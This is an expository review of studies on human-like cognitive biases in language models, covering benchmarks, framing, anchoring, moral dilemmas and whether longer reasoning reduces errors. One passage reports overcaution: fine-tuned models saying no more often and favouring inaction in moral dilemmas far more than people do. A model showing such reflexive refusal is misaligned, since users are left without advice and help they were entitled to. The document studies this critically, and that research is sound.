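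A model that passes one check may fail another. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five models broke the conjunction rule in 0% to 10% of cases. When tested on whether their estimates moved in the right direction as a dose increased, the same models got 28% to 33% of comparisons backwards.

### Famous puzzles

A model can solve a puzzle without reasoning if it has already read the solution. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests for this by rewording exam questions without changing the knowledge they require. A model that reasons from what it knows should do equally well on both versions, unless the new wording is harder to understand.

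In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe built to give software quick choices and probabilities instead of text. They gave it the classic conjunction problem and an edited version that no longer matched the well-known original. Both versions compared a job with the same job plus membership of an activist group, so the logic and the right answer were the same. They ran each version 500 times, reversing the order of the answers in half the runs. Jev was right all 500 times on the original and wrong all 500 times on the edited version, with an average confidence of about 95% in its wrong answers.

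The researchers say their result doesn't establish that Jev had memorised the original, and their follow-up experiment supports this caution. They wrote 30 more conjunction problems that varied in topic, wording, language and the plausibility of the extra detail, and ran each one 500 times. Jev chose the wrong answer 54% of the time. It got eleven problems right every time and nine wrong every time.

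If the original and edited versions were just two more problems of this kind, the chance that Jev would always get the first right and always get the second wrong would be 11/30 × 9/30, or 11%, so the difference could be luck. Rewriting also did no harm on another task, where Jev solved six classic trick questions and three adapted ones every time. It is clearer that Jev doesn't apply the conjunction rule reliably, which testing only the famous version would not have shown.

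Jev's probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Jev texts that each had exactly one of three labels and asked for the probability of each label separately. The three probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14. TypeSafe trains Jev to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements it rates at 80% should be true. A model can meet that standard on average and still give inconsistent probabilities for individual cases.

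The obvious remedy for memorisation is to write new problems. Potash replaced real names with invented ones, and Jhang wrote new character sketches. One of Jhang's sketches describes Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees. The model estimates how likely he is to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. In a separate conversation, it estimates how likely he is to drive a truck.

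When the two statements appear in separate conversations, the model cannot compare them, but its estimates can also differ by chance. If a model's average estimate is 2% for both statements and its answers vary a little, it could break the rule in nearly half of the pairs without any consistent error. Jhang allows for this by comparing average estimates instead of counting violations.

### Many answers, few problems

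The first part of the Jev experiment produced a thousand answers to only two problems. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated answers from one model like answers from different people makes results look more certain than they are.

Suppose a study uses k problems and collects m answers to each. The score varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of σₚ, and between repeated answers to the same problem with a standard deviation of σᵣ. The standard error, which measures how far the study's average is likely to be from the true one, is then

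$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{km}}$$

If both standard deviations are 0.3, then five problems with ten answers each give a standard error of 0.14. An experimenter who counted all 50 answers as independent would report 0.06. Collecting 1,000 answers to each problem would only lower the true figure to 0.13, because extra answers don't reduce the error caused by differences between problems. Kraishan collected 12,350 answers but had only five problems for each bias, and correctly based the statistical tests on those five. As a result, some effects that pointed the same way in all seven models were not statistically significant.

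In a paired-prompt test, collecting too few answers can make chance variation look like a bias. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that an experimenter who takes one answer per prompt can mistake that variation for an effect of the wording.

Researchers can also easily try many prompts and report only the ones that worked. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends listing the planned tests in advance and disclosing abandoned prompts. Jhang's study shows how much this can matter. Jhang first published a list of 45 planned tests of whether a model's answers change when it is asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. Eleven showed an effect in the predicted direction, and only one of those effects was larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as worth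 caring about.

The order of the answers can also affect the result. In one of Imperatrice and colleagues' problems, Jev had to choose between a programme that eliminated one risk and another that prevented more harm overall. It chose the programme that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time when that option came last, but only 65.6% when it came first. Such changes may not show up in overall accuracy. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that when researchers tried eight orders, accuracy hardly changed but the set of problems that Jev failed grew by about 28%. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order in a random half of their tests, which helps balance out a preference for the first or last option.

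### Which answer is correct?

The paired-prompt test assumes that the added detail is irrelevant, which is sometimes disputable. In the marketing example, a model could reasonably take the question about 87% as a hint from someone who knows what such campaigns cost. Jhang separates this kind of inference from an error by presenting the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. Moving an estimate towards the random number is a mistake, but a model that doesn't know the answer may sensibly move towards the reliable figure.

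Tests for status quo bias raise a similar difficulty. The models Malberg and colleagues tested preferred change, but Jhang cites other experiments in which models preferred to keep things as they were. Prompts in such studies often combine several features, such as labelling the current option, preselecting a choice and suggesting that someone recommends it. A recommendation can be a good reason to choose something, so a model that follows one isn't necessarily biased.

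Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is a harder case. Kraishan's models shifted strongly in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan suggests that someone who chose the option with the best average payoff would shift the same way on these problems. If so, the two versions of each problem differ in a way that matters to the decision, and a perfectly rational model would also get a large score.

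## Do current AI models show the classic human biases?

In the early 2020s, psychologists began testing language models on classic puzzles from psychology. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023) that GPT-3 solved standard puzzles about as well as people do, but that small changes to the wording could make its answers badly wrong. In the same year, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues compared successive models on new puzzles similar to the bat-and-ball problem. The earliest models often misunderstood the question. Larger models, up to and including GPT-3, increasingly gave the same tempting wrong answer as people. The first ChatGPT models, which came later, mostly answered correctly.

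That evidence suggested that models go through a phase of human-like bias before they reason well. But later studies covered more biases and found that some errors shrank from one generation of models to the next while others grew.

### Beliefs and preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions from the psychology literature to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, asking each question 100 times. Ten questions concern beliefs about what is true or likely, and cover biases such as base-rate neglect, anchoring and the conjunction fallacy. The other six concern preferences between options. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (matching the usual human mistake) or neither.

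Newer and larger models answered questions about beliefs more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. But newer and larger models answered questions about preferences less rationally and more like humans. The older Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question out of six, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Across the four companies' models, the newer large ones were 41 percentage points more likely than the older ones to answer a belief question rationally, and 23 points less likely to answer a preference question that way.

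One of the preference questions comes in two parts. In the first, you have just received 1,000 dollars and must choose between a coin flip for another 1,000 and a certain 500. In the second, you have received 2,000 dollars and must choose between a coin flip that could lose you 1,000 and a certain loss of 500. In both parts, the certain option leaves you with 1,500 dollars and the coin flip leaves you with 1,000 or 2,000. Most people take the certain gain in the first part but gamble to avoid the certain loss in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B chose the certain option in both parts in all 100 runs.

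It isn't obvious how bad this mistake is. Someone who switches has an inconsistent attitude to risk, but they have no false belief about the odds and lose nothing in the long run, because every option is worth 1,500 dollars on average. Bini and colleagues count only the cautious pair of answers as rational, although someone who gambled both times would be just as consistent.

The best example of a belief task is a forecasting exercise. The researchers generated series of numbers with the rule

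$$x_t = \rho\, x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where ε is a random shock and ρ, the persistence, sets how much of the last value carries over to the next. If the last value was 40 and ρ is 0.2, the best forecast is 8. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.6 would forecast 24. People tend to make this error, treating passing fluctuations as if they will last. Each model saw a chart of 40 past values and forecast the next ones. The forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied close to the true persistence, while three models that the researchers class as smaller overestimated it, as people do. Memorisation can't explain this result, because the series were new.

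The same three large models looked biased when they had to forecast five steps ahead, but the researchers' measure exaggerates small errors. The right forecast at that distance is ρ⁵ times the last value, where ρ is the persistence of the series, so the researchers took a fifth root to calculate the persistence a forecast implied. If ρ is zero and the last value was 40, the right forecast is 0. A model that forecasts 1.25 is off by very little, since a typical shock in these series is 20. But 1.25/40 is 0.5⁵, so the model's implied persistence is 0.5, which looks like a serious bias.

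It is harder to explain away the finding that next-step forecasts became more biased when the researchers told the models the form of the rule and that ρ lay between 0 and 1. The same information makes no difference to people's forecasts.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that models' preferences become more human-like because companies train the models on human ratings, and that their beliefs become more accurate because larger models learn more about the statistics of the world. The evidence on preferences rests on only six questions. They also treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4 when comparing models by size, although OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size and it scored higher than GPT-4 on a standard knowledge test.

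Bini and colleagues also showed six models the price charts of 1,000 stocks and asked how much they would invest in each. People invest more in a stock when the days that stand out on its chart were good ones. The researchers conclude that larger models behave more like people on this task too. But on one of their two measures, only Claude 3 Opus showed the human tendency. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction, though it was weaker than in their smaller counterparts.

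*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that real-world performance should determine whether a model keeps a bias. This is a sensible test for preferences. A saver might want a financial assistant to share an ordinary person's dislike of losses, but wouldn't want it to misread a trend.

Some choices, however, have a right answer. According to *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, models that learn from past outcomes in the prompt tend to favour options that did well compared with their alternatives, which sometimes earns them less reward. Suppose option A gave 5 points when its alternative gave 3, and option B gave 8 when its alternative gave 10. A model with this bias may pick A over B, even though the prompt contains all the information it needs to see that B gives more points.

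### Counting biased answers

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, used far more questions. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, made 25 variations of each by swapping details, and wrote every variation at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. They ran the prompts on 45 models, some at several randomness settings, and collected over 2.8 million answers.

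On average, 18% to 57% of answers matched the bias, depending on the model. The lowest rate was from o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and the highest was from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

| Bias | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation (favouring what one already believes) | 3% | 1% | 14% | 60% |
| Availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) | 2% | 4% | 11% | 36% |
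| Framing | 6% | 19% | 26% | 70% |
| Anchoring | 28% | 21% | 21% | 44% |
| Prospect theory (avoiding risk of loss) | 19% | 25% | 26% | 59% |
| Interpretation (reading good or bad into ambiguity) | 22% | 15% | 22% | 79% |
| Overattribution (blaming character, not circumstances) | 34% | 11% | 46% | 54% |
| Representativeness (judging by resemblance) | 28% | 47% | 45% | 57% |

The framing scores are the easiest to interpret. Knipper and colleagues give the example of two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. One subtraction shows that the first is better, because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, gave the biased answer to 84% of the framing problems. Reasoning models did especially well at avoiding this bias compared with other models of their size.

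The representativeness scores are much less convincing. In the researchers' example, you meet an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt. They count it as biased to say that the smartly dressed one is the therapist, on the grounds that either could be. But clothes are evidence. If half of electricians wear overalls to work and 1 therapist in 100 does, and everyone else dresses smartly, the odds that the person in overalls is the electrician are

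$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.01 \times 0.5} = 99$$

to 1. A model that ignored the clothes would be making an error close to base-rate neglect, by throwing away a relevant fact. To the extent that the other representativeness problems resemble this one, the 47% for GPT-4.1 may partly reflect good reasoning.

A similar problem arises in another example, which offers a choice between a certain 100 coins and a gamble that averages 150 but has a 20% chance of losing 50. The certain 100 counts as the biased choice, yet the theory of rational choice that Bini and colleagues use as their standard allows people to accept a lower average payoff to avoid risk.

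The headline figures also lack a baseline, because the researchers did not compare each answer with the answer to a neutral version of the problem. A model that picked at random would often choose the biased option, so a tiny model's score of 57% may reflect confusion more than human-like thinking.

### Shifts larger than people's

A paired-prompt test avoids the baseline problem. Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier used one to study medical recommendations in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (NEJM AI). According to Petrova (2025), *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, they wrote two versions of a clinical scenario for each of ten biases, with identical clinical facts. They then had GPT-4 answer both versions as each of 500 invented clinicians, who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location.

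GPT-4 showed a bias in nine of the ten scenarios. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the scenario gave the survival rate, but in 12% when it gave the mortality rate for the same surgery. That gap of 63 percentage points is larger than the 34-point gap that earlier studies of human physicians found on a similar problem.

The order of the facts also mattered. GPT-4 listed a blood clot in the lungs as a possible diagnosis in every case when the description began with the patient coughing up blood, but in only 26% of cases when it began with the patient's history of chronic lung disease. GPT-4 also showed hindsight bias, which means judging a decision by an outcome that nobody could have known in advance. It rated a treatment as inappropriate in 85% of cases when the patient did badly, and in none when the patient did well.

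Base-rate neglect was the exception. GPT-4 correctly calculated the chance of disease after a positive test in 94% of cases in one version and 93% in the other. Although it could do this calculation, which most physicians get wrong, its advice about an operation depended on whether the prompt gave the number of survivors or the number of deaths.

These results are limited because one model played all 500 clinicians and each bias was tested with a single scenario. Asking a model to play a clinician may also lead it to copy clinicians' mistakes, although this wouldn't explain a framing effect nearly twice as large as the one in real clinicians. The other model in the study, Gemini 1.0 Pro, showed no framing effect on the surgery question, and some of its biases ran in the opposite direction from people's. Both models date from 2023.

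Models' moral advice shows a similar exaggeration of human biases. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 people from a representative American sample on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Thirteen dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, required weighing good and bad consequences against a moral rule. The other nine, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

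The models were more altruistic than people on the second kind. They showed a stronger omission bias than people on the first kind, meaning they were more inclined to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues found the same bias in two further studies with 474 and 491 people, the second of which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

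Omission bias may not be an error, since many moral theories hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. *OMIT the Action* (2026) objects that the experiments measured only the conflict between good consequences and moral rules, using just 13 pairs of scenarios and a few model families.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that when helping others meant changing course, the models chose to help about half the time, much as people did. When helping meant carrying on as before, the models chose it 99.25% of the time on average, while people still chose it about half the time. It is hard to think of a moral principle that would make helping almost compulsory only when it requires no change.

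### Condemning one's own reasoning

People sometimes object when others reason the same way they do. Vitali and Banaji, whose hospital experiment tested how well GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet apply Bayes' rule, also tested the models for this double standard. Each model completed 840 sessions. In each one, it first estimated whether a man or woman who had spoken to air traffic control was the pilot or the flight attendant. After some unrelated trivia, it read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" had concluded the man was more likely to be a doctor. The model then rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice.

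People who had done the same exercise gave median ratings of 3 to 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1. Claude gave the lowest possible mark for fairness and justice in every session. Vitali and Banaji call the models' low ratings Bayesian hypocrisy, because both models had just treated a person's sex as evidence about their job.

The charge of hypocrisy fits people better than it fits the models. In the hospital experiment, the models had almost always answered that no nurse performs surgery. If that were true, the man and the woman would both be certain to be doctors, and Person X would be wrong to think the man more likely to be one. People tended to answer that some nurses do perform surgery, so this defence is weaker for them.

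Three other scenarios are a fairer test, because they involve things that many people do outside the job in question. Person X judged that a man carving a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman doing the same, and made similar judgements about firefighters and construction workers. People condemned these judgements less than the one about the doctor, and did not significantly condemn the one about construction workers. The models condemned all three strongly. But in these sessions the models did not make their own estimates first, so the results are clearer evidence of harsh judgement than of inconsistency.

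The harshness sometimes affected what a model did as well as how it rated Person X. In a game where the models could give Person X up to 30 imaginary cents, Claude gave nothing if Person X thought the man more likely to be a doctor, and 15 cents if Person X thought the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave about the same in both cases.

Vitali and Banaji's standard is hard to reconcile with the one in Knipper and colleagues' example. A model loses points in one study for treating someone's clothes as evidence of their job, and in the other for condemning a person who treats someone's sex as evidence of their job.

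### Reasoning in character

People also reason worse when they want a particular conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether models do the same when a prompt assigns them an identity. They gave eight models eight personas based on political and social characteristics, then set them two tasks from experiments on people. In one, the models had to tell true headlines from misinformation, and they did up to 9% worse with a persona than without one.

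The other task gave the models the relevant numbers and asked what they showed about a scientific question. On gun control, models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to read the numbers correctly when the true result supported that persona's side. A 90% increase would, for example, take a model from 40% correct when the result went against its persona's side to 76% when the result supported it. The 90% figure and the one for the first task are the largest effects in the study, and typical effects may be much smaller.

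When a model assigned a partisan persona misreads a table, it may only be following instructions. But people often assign a persona to set a tone or suit an audience, and they may not expect it to affect how the model reads evidence.

### Errors that people rarely make

Cheung and colleagues also found that the models tended to contradict themselves by answering "no" to opposite versions of the same question. For example, if your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on the call and not help. This error is much weaker in people, if it exists in them at all. According to 404 Media, the wording of the Reddit dilemmas changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.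 Unlike omission bias, contradicting yourself this way is a mistake by any moral standard, and it means that the phrasing of a question can determine the advice a user receives.

To find out where both biases came from, the researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta had trained as a chatbot showed the biases, but the version without that training did not. Neither did a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. So the biases probably did not come straight from human text.

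Models can also prefer an answer because of its label. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* reports that Llama 3.1 chose the option labelled B in 77% of cases. With one combination of symbols and wording, it chose the option marked with a percent sign 99% of the time. A change that reduces bias in one model can increase it in another. Asking for a justification weakened GPT-4's preference for the first option in a list but strengthened GPT-3's.

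Even when a model shares a human bias, it may not share what limits the bias in people. People asked to improve something usually add to it, even when they could remove something instead. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* compares people with GPT-4 on tasks such as making a pattern symmetrical or revising a summary. Both preferred to add. When removing something was quicker, people added less often, but GPT-4 added more often. People seem to use adding as a shortcut and rely on it less when it takes more work.

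### Which biases have lasted?

Base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy have faded the most, at least on problems that state every number. GPT-4 gave the rational answer to the classic version of each in all 100 of Bini and colleagues' runs, and the models that Potash tested in late 2026 were nearly exact on simple probability problems. Both types of problem can be solved with a standard method, which may be why these errors faded early. The errors can still return when the wording is unfamiliar, as Jev's failures on new conjunction problems show.

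Current models still show anchoring. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model least susceptible to it in Knipper and colleagues' study, gave the biased answer 19% of the time, and in Kraishan's 2026 tests, anchors moved models' answers in the same direction as people's. Framing also still affects answers, but the direction varies. It moved answers in the same direction as people's in the older models that Malberg and colleagues tested, but in the opposite direction in the models Kraishan tested.

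For some biases, models did not consistently match the human pattern. Malberg and colleagues found that models tended to prefer change in management decisions, where people usually prefer to leave things alone. Cheung and colleagues tested models of about the same age and found a strong preference for inaction in moral decisions, so general caution can't explain both results. In Kraishan's tests, models also reversed the human pattern of loss aversion, though that may have been the rational choice.

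The evidence on omission bias, hindsight and Bayesian hypocrisy is older. Wang and Redelmeier, Cheung and colleagues, and Vitali and Banaji all used models released by early 2025, which companies have since replaced several times. Their results are good evidence that a model can calculate well and still give advice that depends on wording, but weak evidence of how often late-2026 models do so.

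## Does thinking for longer remove the errors?

Someone who thinks the ball costs 10 shillings can often find the right answer by stopping to check. Psychologists explain this with dual-process theory, in which fast, automatic judgement produces a first answer and slow, deliberate reasoning can override it. On this view, biases such as anchoring and framing come from fast judgement, so they should shrink when people deliberate.

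A model that answers immediately resembles fast judgement, and a reasoning model's written working resembles deliberation. If the resemblance is close enough, the theory suggests that a model's biases should shrink as it uses more thinking tokens.

Early evidence partly supported the idea that thinking for longer removes errors. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), an early version of Hagendorff and colleagues' study of bat-and-ball puzzles, found that the first ChatGPT models often wrote out their working without being asked. When the researchers demanded the shortest possible answer with no explanation, the models did worse but still solved most of the puzzles, so written working only partly explained their success.

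### A direct test

Kraishan tested the prediction in October 2026 on 30 of Malberg and colleagues' problems, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing project because of what one has already put into it). The seven models came from four families. In each family, Kraishan compared a reasoning model with a closely related model that answers directly. For GPT-5.1, the comparison was with the same model with thinking switched off.

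Kraishan ran the reasoning models with thinking ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. For each combination of model and ceiling, he collected ten answers to each of the two versions of every problem and ten to a third version of each anchoring problem, for a total of 650. The 19 combinations took 12,350 calls.

A ceiling only limits how long a model may think, so Kraishan also recorded how many thinking tokens each call used. The averages were very different from the ceilings.

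| Model | Ceiling 0 | Ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |

Claude stayed within its ceilings but never came close to the larger ones. Kraishan reached all the models through an intermediary service, which converted the three higher ceilings for GPT-5.1 into a single effort setting. Between the second column and the last, GPT-5.1's ceiling rose eightfold but its thinking rose by only two tokens. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept thinking at a ceiling of zero, and most of their calls exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling. Kraishan therefore based the analysis on the tokens that models actually used.

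The reasoning models were not reliably less biased than their comparators. The size of their bias score, which measures how far an irrelevant detail shifts the answer, was 0.031 higher on average (p = .157, 95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074). Thinking could have reduced the bias slightly, but a large reduction is unlikely, because the low end of the interval is small next to typical scores of 0.24 to 0.30.

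No model's bias reliably fell as it used more tokens, either. The evidence is clearest for Claude, because the length of its thinking did vary with the ceiling, from nothing to about 800 tokens on some problems. Its bias score changed by +0.003 for each doubling of tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. The evidence on Qwen3 is weaker. One analysis showed a change of −0.066 per doubling, which would be a substantial improvement if real, and another showed a slight increase, but neither result was statistically significant.

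The size of the score may also miss some improvements in reasoning. The average shift was largest on the loss aversion problems, where the models may have been choosing the option with the best average payoff. If thinking helped a model calculate payoffs, this measure would count the improvement as more bias.

That doubt applies less to anchoring, because it was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans. Its average score was +0.163, which means the arbitrary number moved the answer by about 16 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. Every model scored between 0.11 and 0.20. Thinking for longer did not weaken the effect.

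Kraishan also added an instruction to the anchoring problems, asking the model to restate every number in the prompt before it answered. This lowered anchoring on all five problems (p = .057). With only five problems, a simple count of how many improved could not have reached the usual threshold of .05, because five coin flips all land the same way one time in 16. The larger concern is that the instruction removed less than a tenth of the bias, an average reduction of 0.015. Anchoring rose slightly in one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.

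The experiment used only five problems per bias, too few to detect modest effects. The models averaged no more than about 3,400 tokens on any problem, so much longer thinking might still help. But Claude could have used 8,192 tokens and stopped after about 620, perhaps because nothing in a question about a marketing budget gave it a reason to continue. All seven models were also older ones by the time the study appeared.

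### Medical advice

Results on medical questions are similar. BiasMedQA is a set of 1,273 written cases for testing seven biases in clinical judgement. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* used it to compare Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning versions of the same models. Reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.0 for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen3. A fourfold increase in the odds would, for example, take a model from 60% correct to 86%.

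However, reasoning did not consistently prevent the biases, and it made Llama more vulnerable to several of them, including recency bias, the tendency to favor a diagnosis that came up recently. A reasoning model can be more sensitive to misleading details and still give better advice. Suppose a misleading detail lowers a direct-answering model's score from 60% to 55% and a reasoning model's from 86% to 76%. The reasoning model loses more points but scores higher with or without the detail.

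Showing the models sample cases of biased answers cut the odds of a biased answer by 90% for Llama and 75% for Qwen3, while instructing them to avoid bias cut the odds by only 40% for both.

A model can also look unbiased because it always gives the same advice. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* put ten scenarios to models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google and compared their answers with those of 2,507 physicians. One model avoided six of the ten biases, but its recommendations were inflexible, which the researchers call model intransigence. They measured it with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how varied a set of answers is:

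$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that recommend option i. The entropy is 1 if a model recommends surgery half the time and radiotherapy the other half, 0.47 if it recommends surgery 90% of the time, and 0 if it always recommends surgery. A model that always recommends surgery will pass a framing test, because its answer is the same under every framing.

Such consistency is good when one treatment is clearly better, but these ten scenarios involved finer judgements. Every model's answers differed significantly from the physicians' in all ten. A low bias score is therefore not enough to show good reasoning, although the difference doesn't prove that the models gave bad advice, since physicians can be wrong too. Four biases also persisted across the models, including hindsight bias and the post hoc fallacy, which is assuming that one event caused another because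 it came first.

*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model on ordinary exam questions. GPT-5.2 answered 193 questions from a British postgraduate medical exam three times in its quick mode and three times in its thinking mode. The quick mode got 94.8% right and the thinking mode 97.2%. Thinking nearly halved the number of wrong answers, from 30 to 16, but the number of questions answered wrongly at least once fell only from 12 to 11.

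On one question, about how a drug disturbs the body's salts, the quick mode was right two times out of three and the thinking mode only once. The thinking mode identified the correct mechanism but rejected it as "too trivial" and searched for a more elaborate one.

*Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* reports an objection from the researchers Rodman and Zwaan that written cases are often designed to lure the reader into a predictable mistake. Such cases show that a bias can occur, but not how often it affects real patients. The objection applies to tests like BiasMedQA more than to the exam, which was designed to test doctors' knowledge.

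### When longer thinking makes answers worse

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question shouldn't affect the answer. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) measured its effect in 13 set-ups where models reasoned before answering. According to AI-Radar's article of the same name, longer reasoning was correlated with more bias towards certain positions in 12 of them (correlations of 0.11 to 0.41).

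Hard questions could explain this pattern, because a model may think for longer about questions it can't answer and then fall back on a favoured position. The researchers allowed for differences in accuracy, and in a separate experiment they cut the working off at different points and had the model continue from there. In one small model, the share of answers that shifted to a favoured position rose from 16% when it resumed from early points to 32% when it resumed from late ones. This suggests that length itself contributes to the bias. The effect was much weaker in the full-size DeepSeek-R1, which showed almost no position bias except in its longest working.

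*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in four small models that chose between economic options. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the position bias about three or more times as large in three of them and reversed its direction in the fourth.

Deliberation sometimes makes people worse at a task too. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six such tasks from psychology to see whether writing out their reasoning also made them worse. GPT-4o's results varied by task.

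| Task | Answering at once | After written working |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits a hidden pattern | 87.5% correct | 64.4% |
| Recognising a face among similar ones | 64% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | 2.9 rounds needed | 12.5 |
| Spotting a logical contradiction (one of three sets) | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | 38% | 40% |
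| Choosing the best of four apartments (easiest set) | 80% | 87% |

Writing out their reasoning consistently hurt performance on the first three tasks for most of the models tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that language is a poor tool for describing faces and complex patterns, for both people and models. On the other three tasks, people and models have different limits. A person comparing apartments has to remember dozens of features, while a model has them all in its context. Models have also read a great deal of formal logic, which the people in the original contradiction experiment had not studied.

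The task with exceptions is a clear case of a model answering wrongly when it has all the relevant facts. The model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, and it received the correct label after every guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten. Each vehicle had its own licence plate, so after the first round the context contained every answer. When GPT-4o answered at once, it usually had all ten right by the second or third round. When it wrote out its reasoning, it relied on the rule that worked for eight vehicles and was still getting only about eight right after 15 rounds. Telling it firmly to match the licence plates solved the problem.

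Liu and colleagues chose tasks where they expected working through the problem to reduce accuracy, so their results don't show how often it does. They also tested models from 2024. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found related failures in reasoning models from 2025. They call it "inverse scaling" when accuracy falls as thinking time rises.

In the simplest task, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant statistics and asked how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time when it answered at once, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long thinking, because it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's o3 resisted these distractions but did badly when the question resembled a famous paradox. In one example, it was told about a room where the chance that two or more people shared a birthday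 was 50.7%, then asked how many rooms there were, to which the correct answer was one. Extra distractors made o3 more accurate here, apparently because they disguised the paradox.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more thinking, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours, which mattered most, and more to sleep and stress. A few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this. By this report's definition, the original mistake was partly due to a missing fact, since the prompt didn't establish how strongly each habit was related to grades.

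Gema and colleagues varied thinking time in two ways. In one set-up they requested a particular amount of thinking. In the other they let the model choose, collected five answers to each question and compared the shortest working with the longest. The first gives better evidence that thinking causes errors, because in the second a model may think for longer after it has become confused. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4's accuracy dipped and then recovered as the requested amount rose, but when it chose its own length, its longer attempts were less accurate. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the fruit question with five distractors fell from 70% to 30%, but only when it chose its own length. Claude's accuracy on that question declined in both set-ups, so longer thinking probably did cause some of its mistakes.

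*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why long thinking and error often occur together. The paper found that a reasoning model forms a guess as soon as it reads the question, and tends to reflect excessively when its later working conflicts with that guess. Fast judgement can therefore affect how the model deliberates, as well as what it would have answered without deliberating.

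### What checking adds

Longer thinking has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) credits extra computation at the time of answering with much of the recent progress in models' reasoning. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high when models thought for longer.

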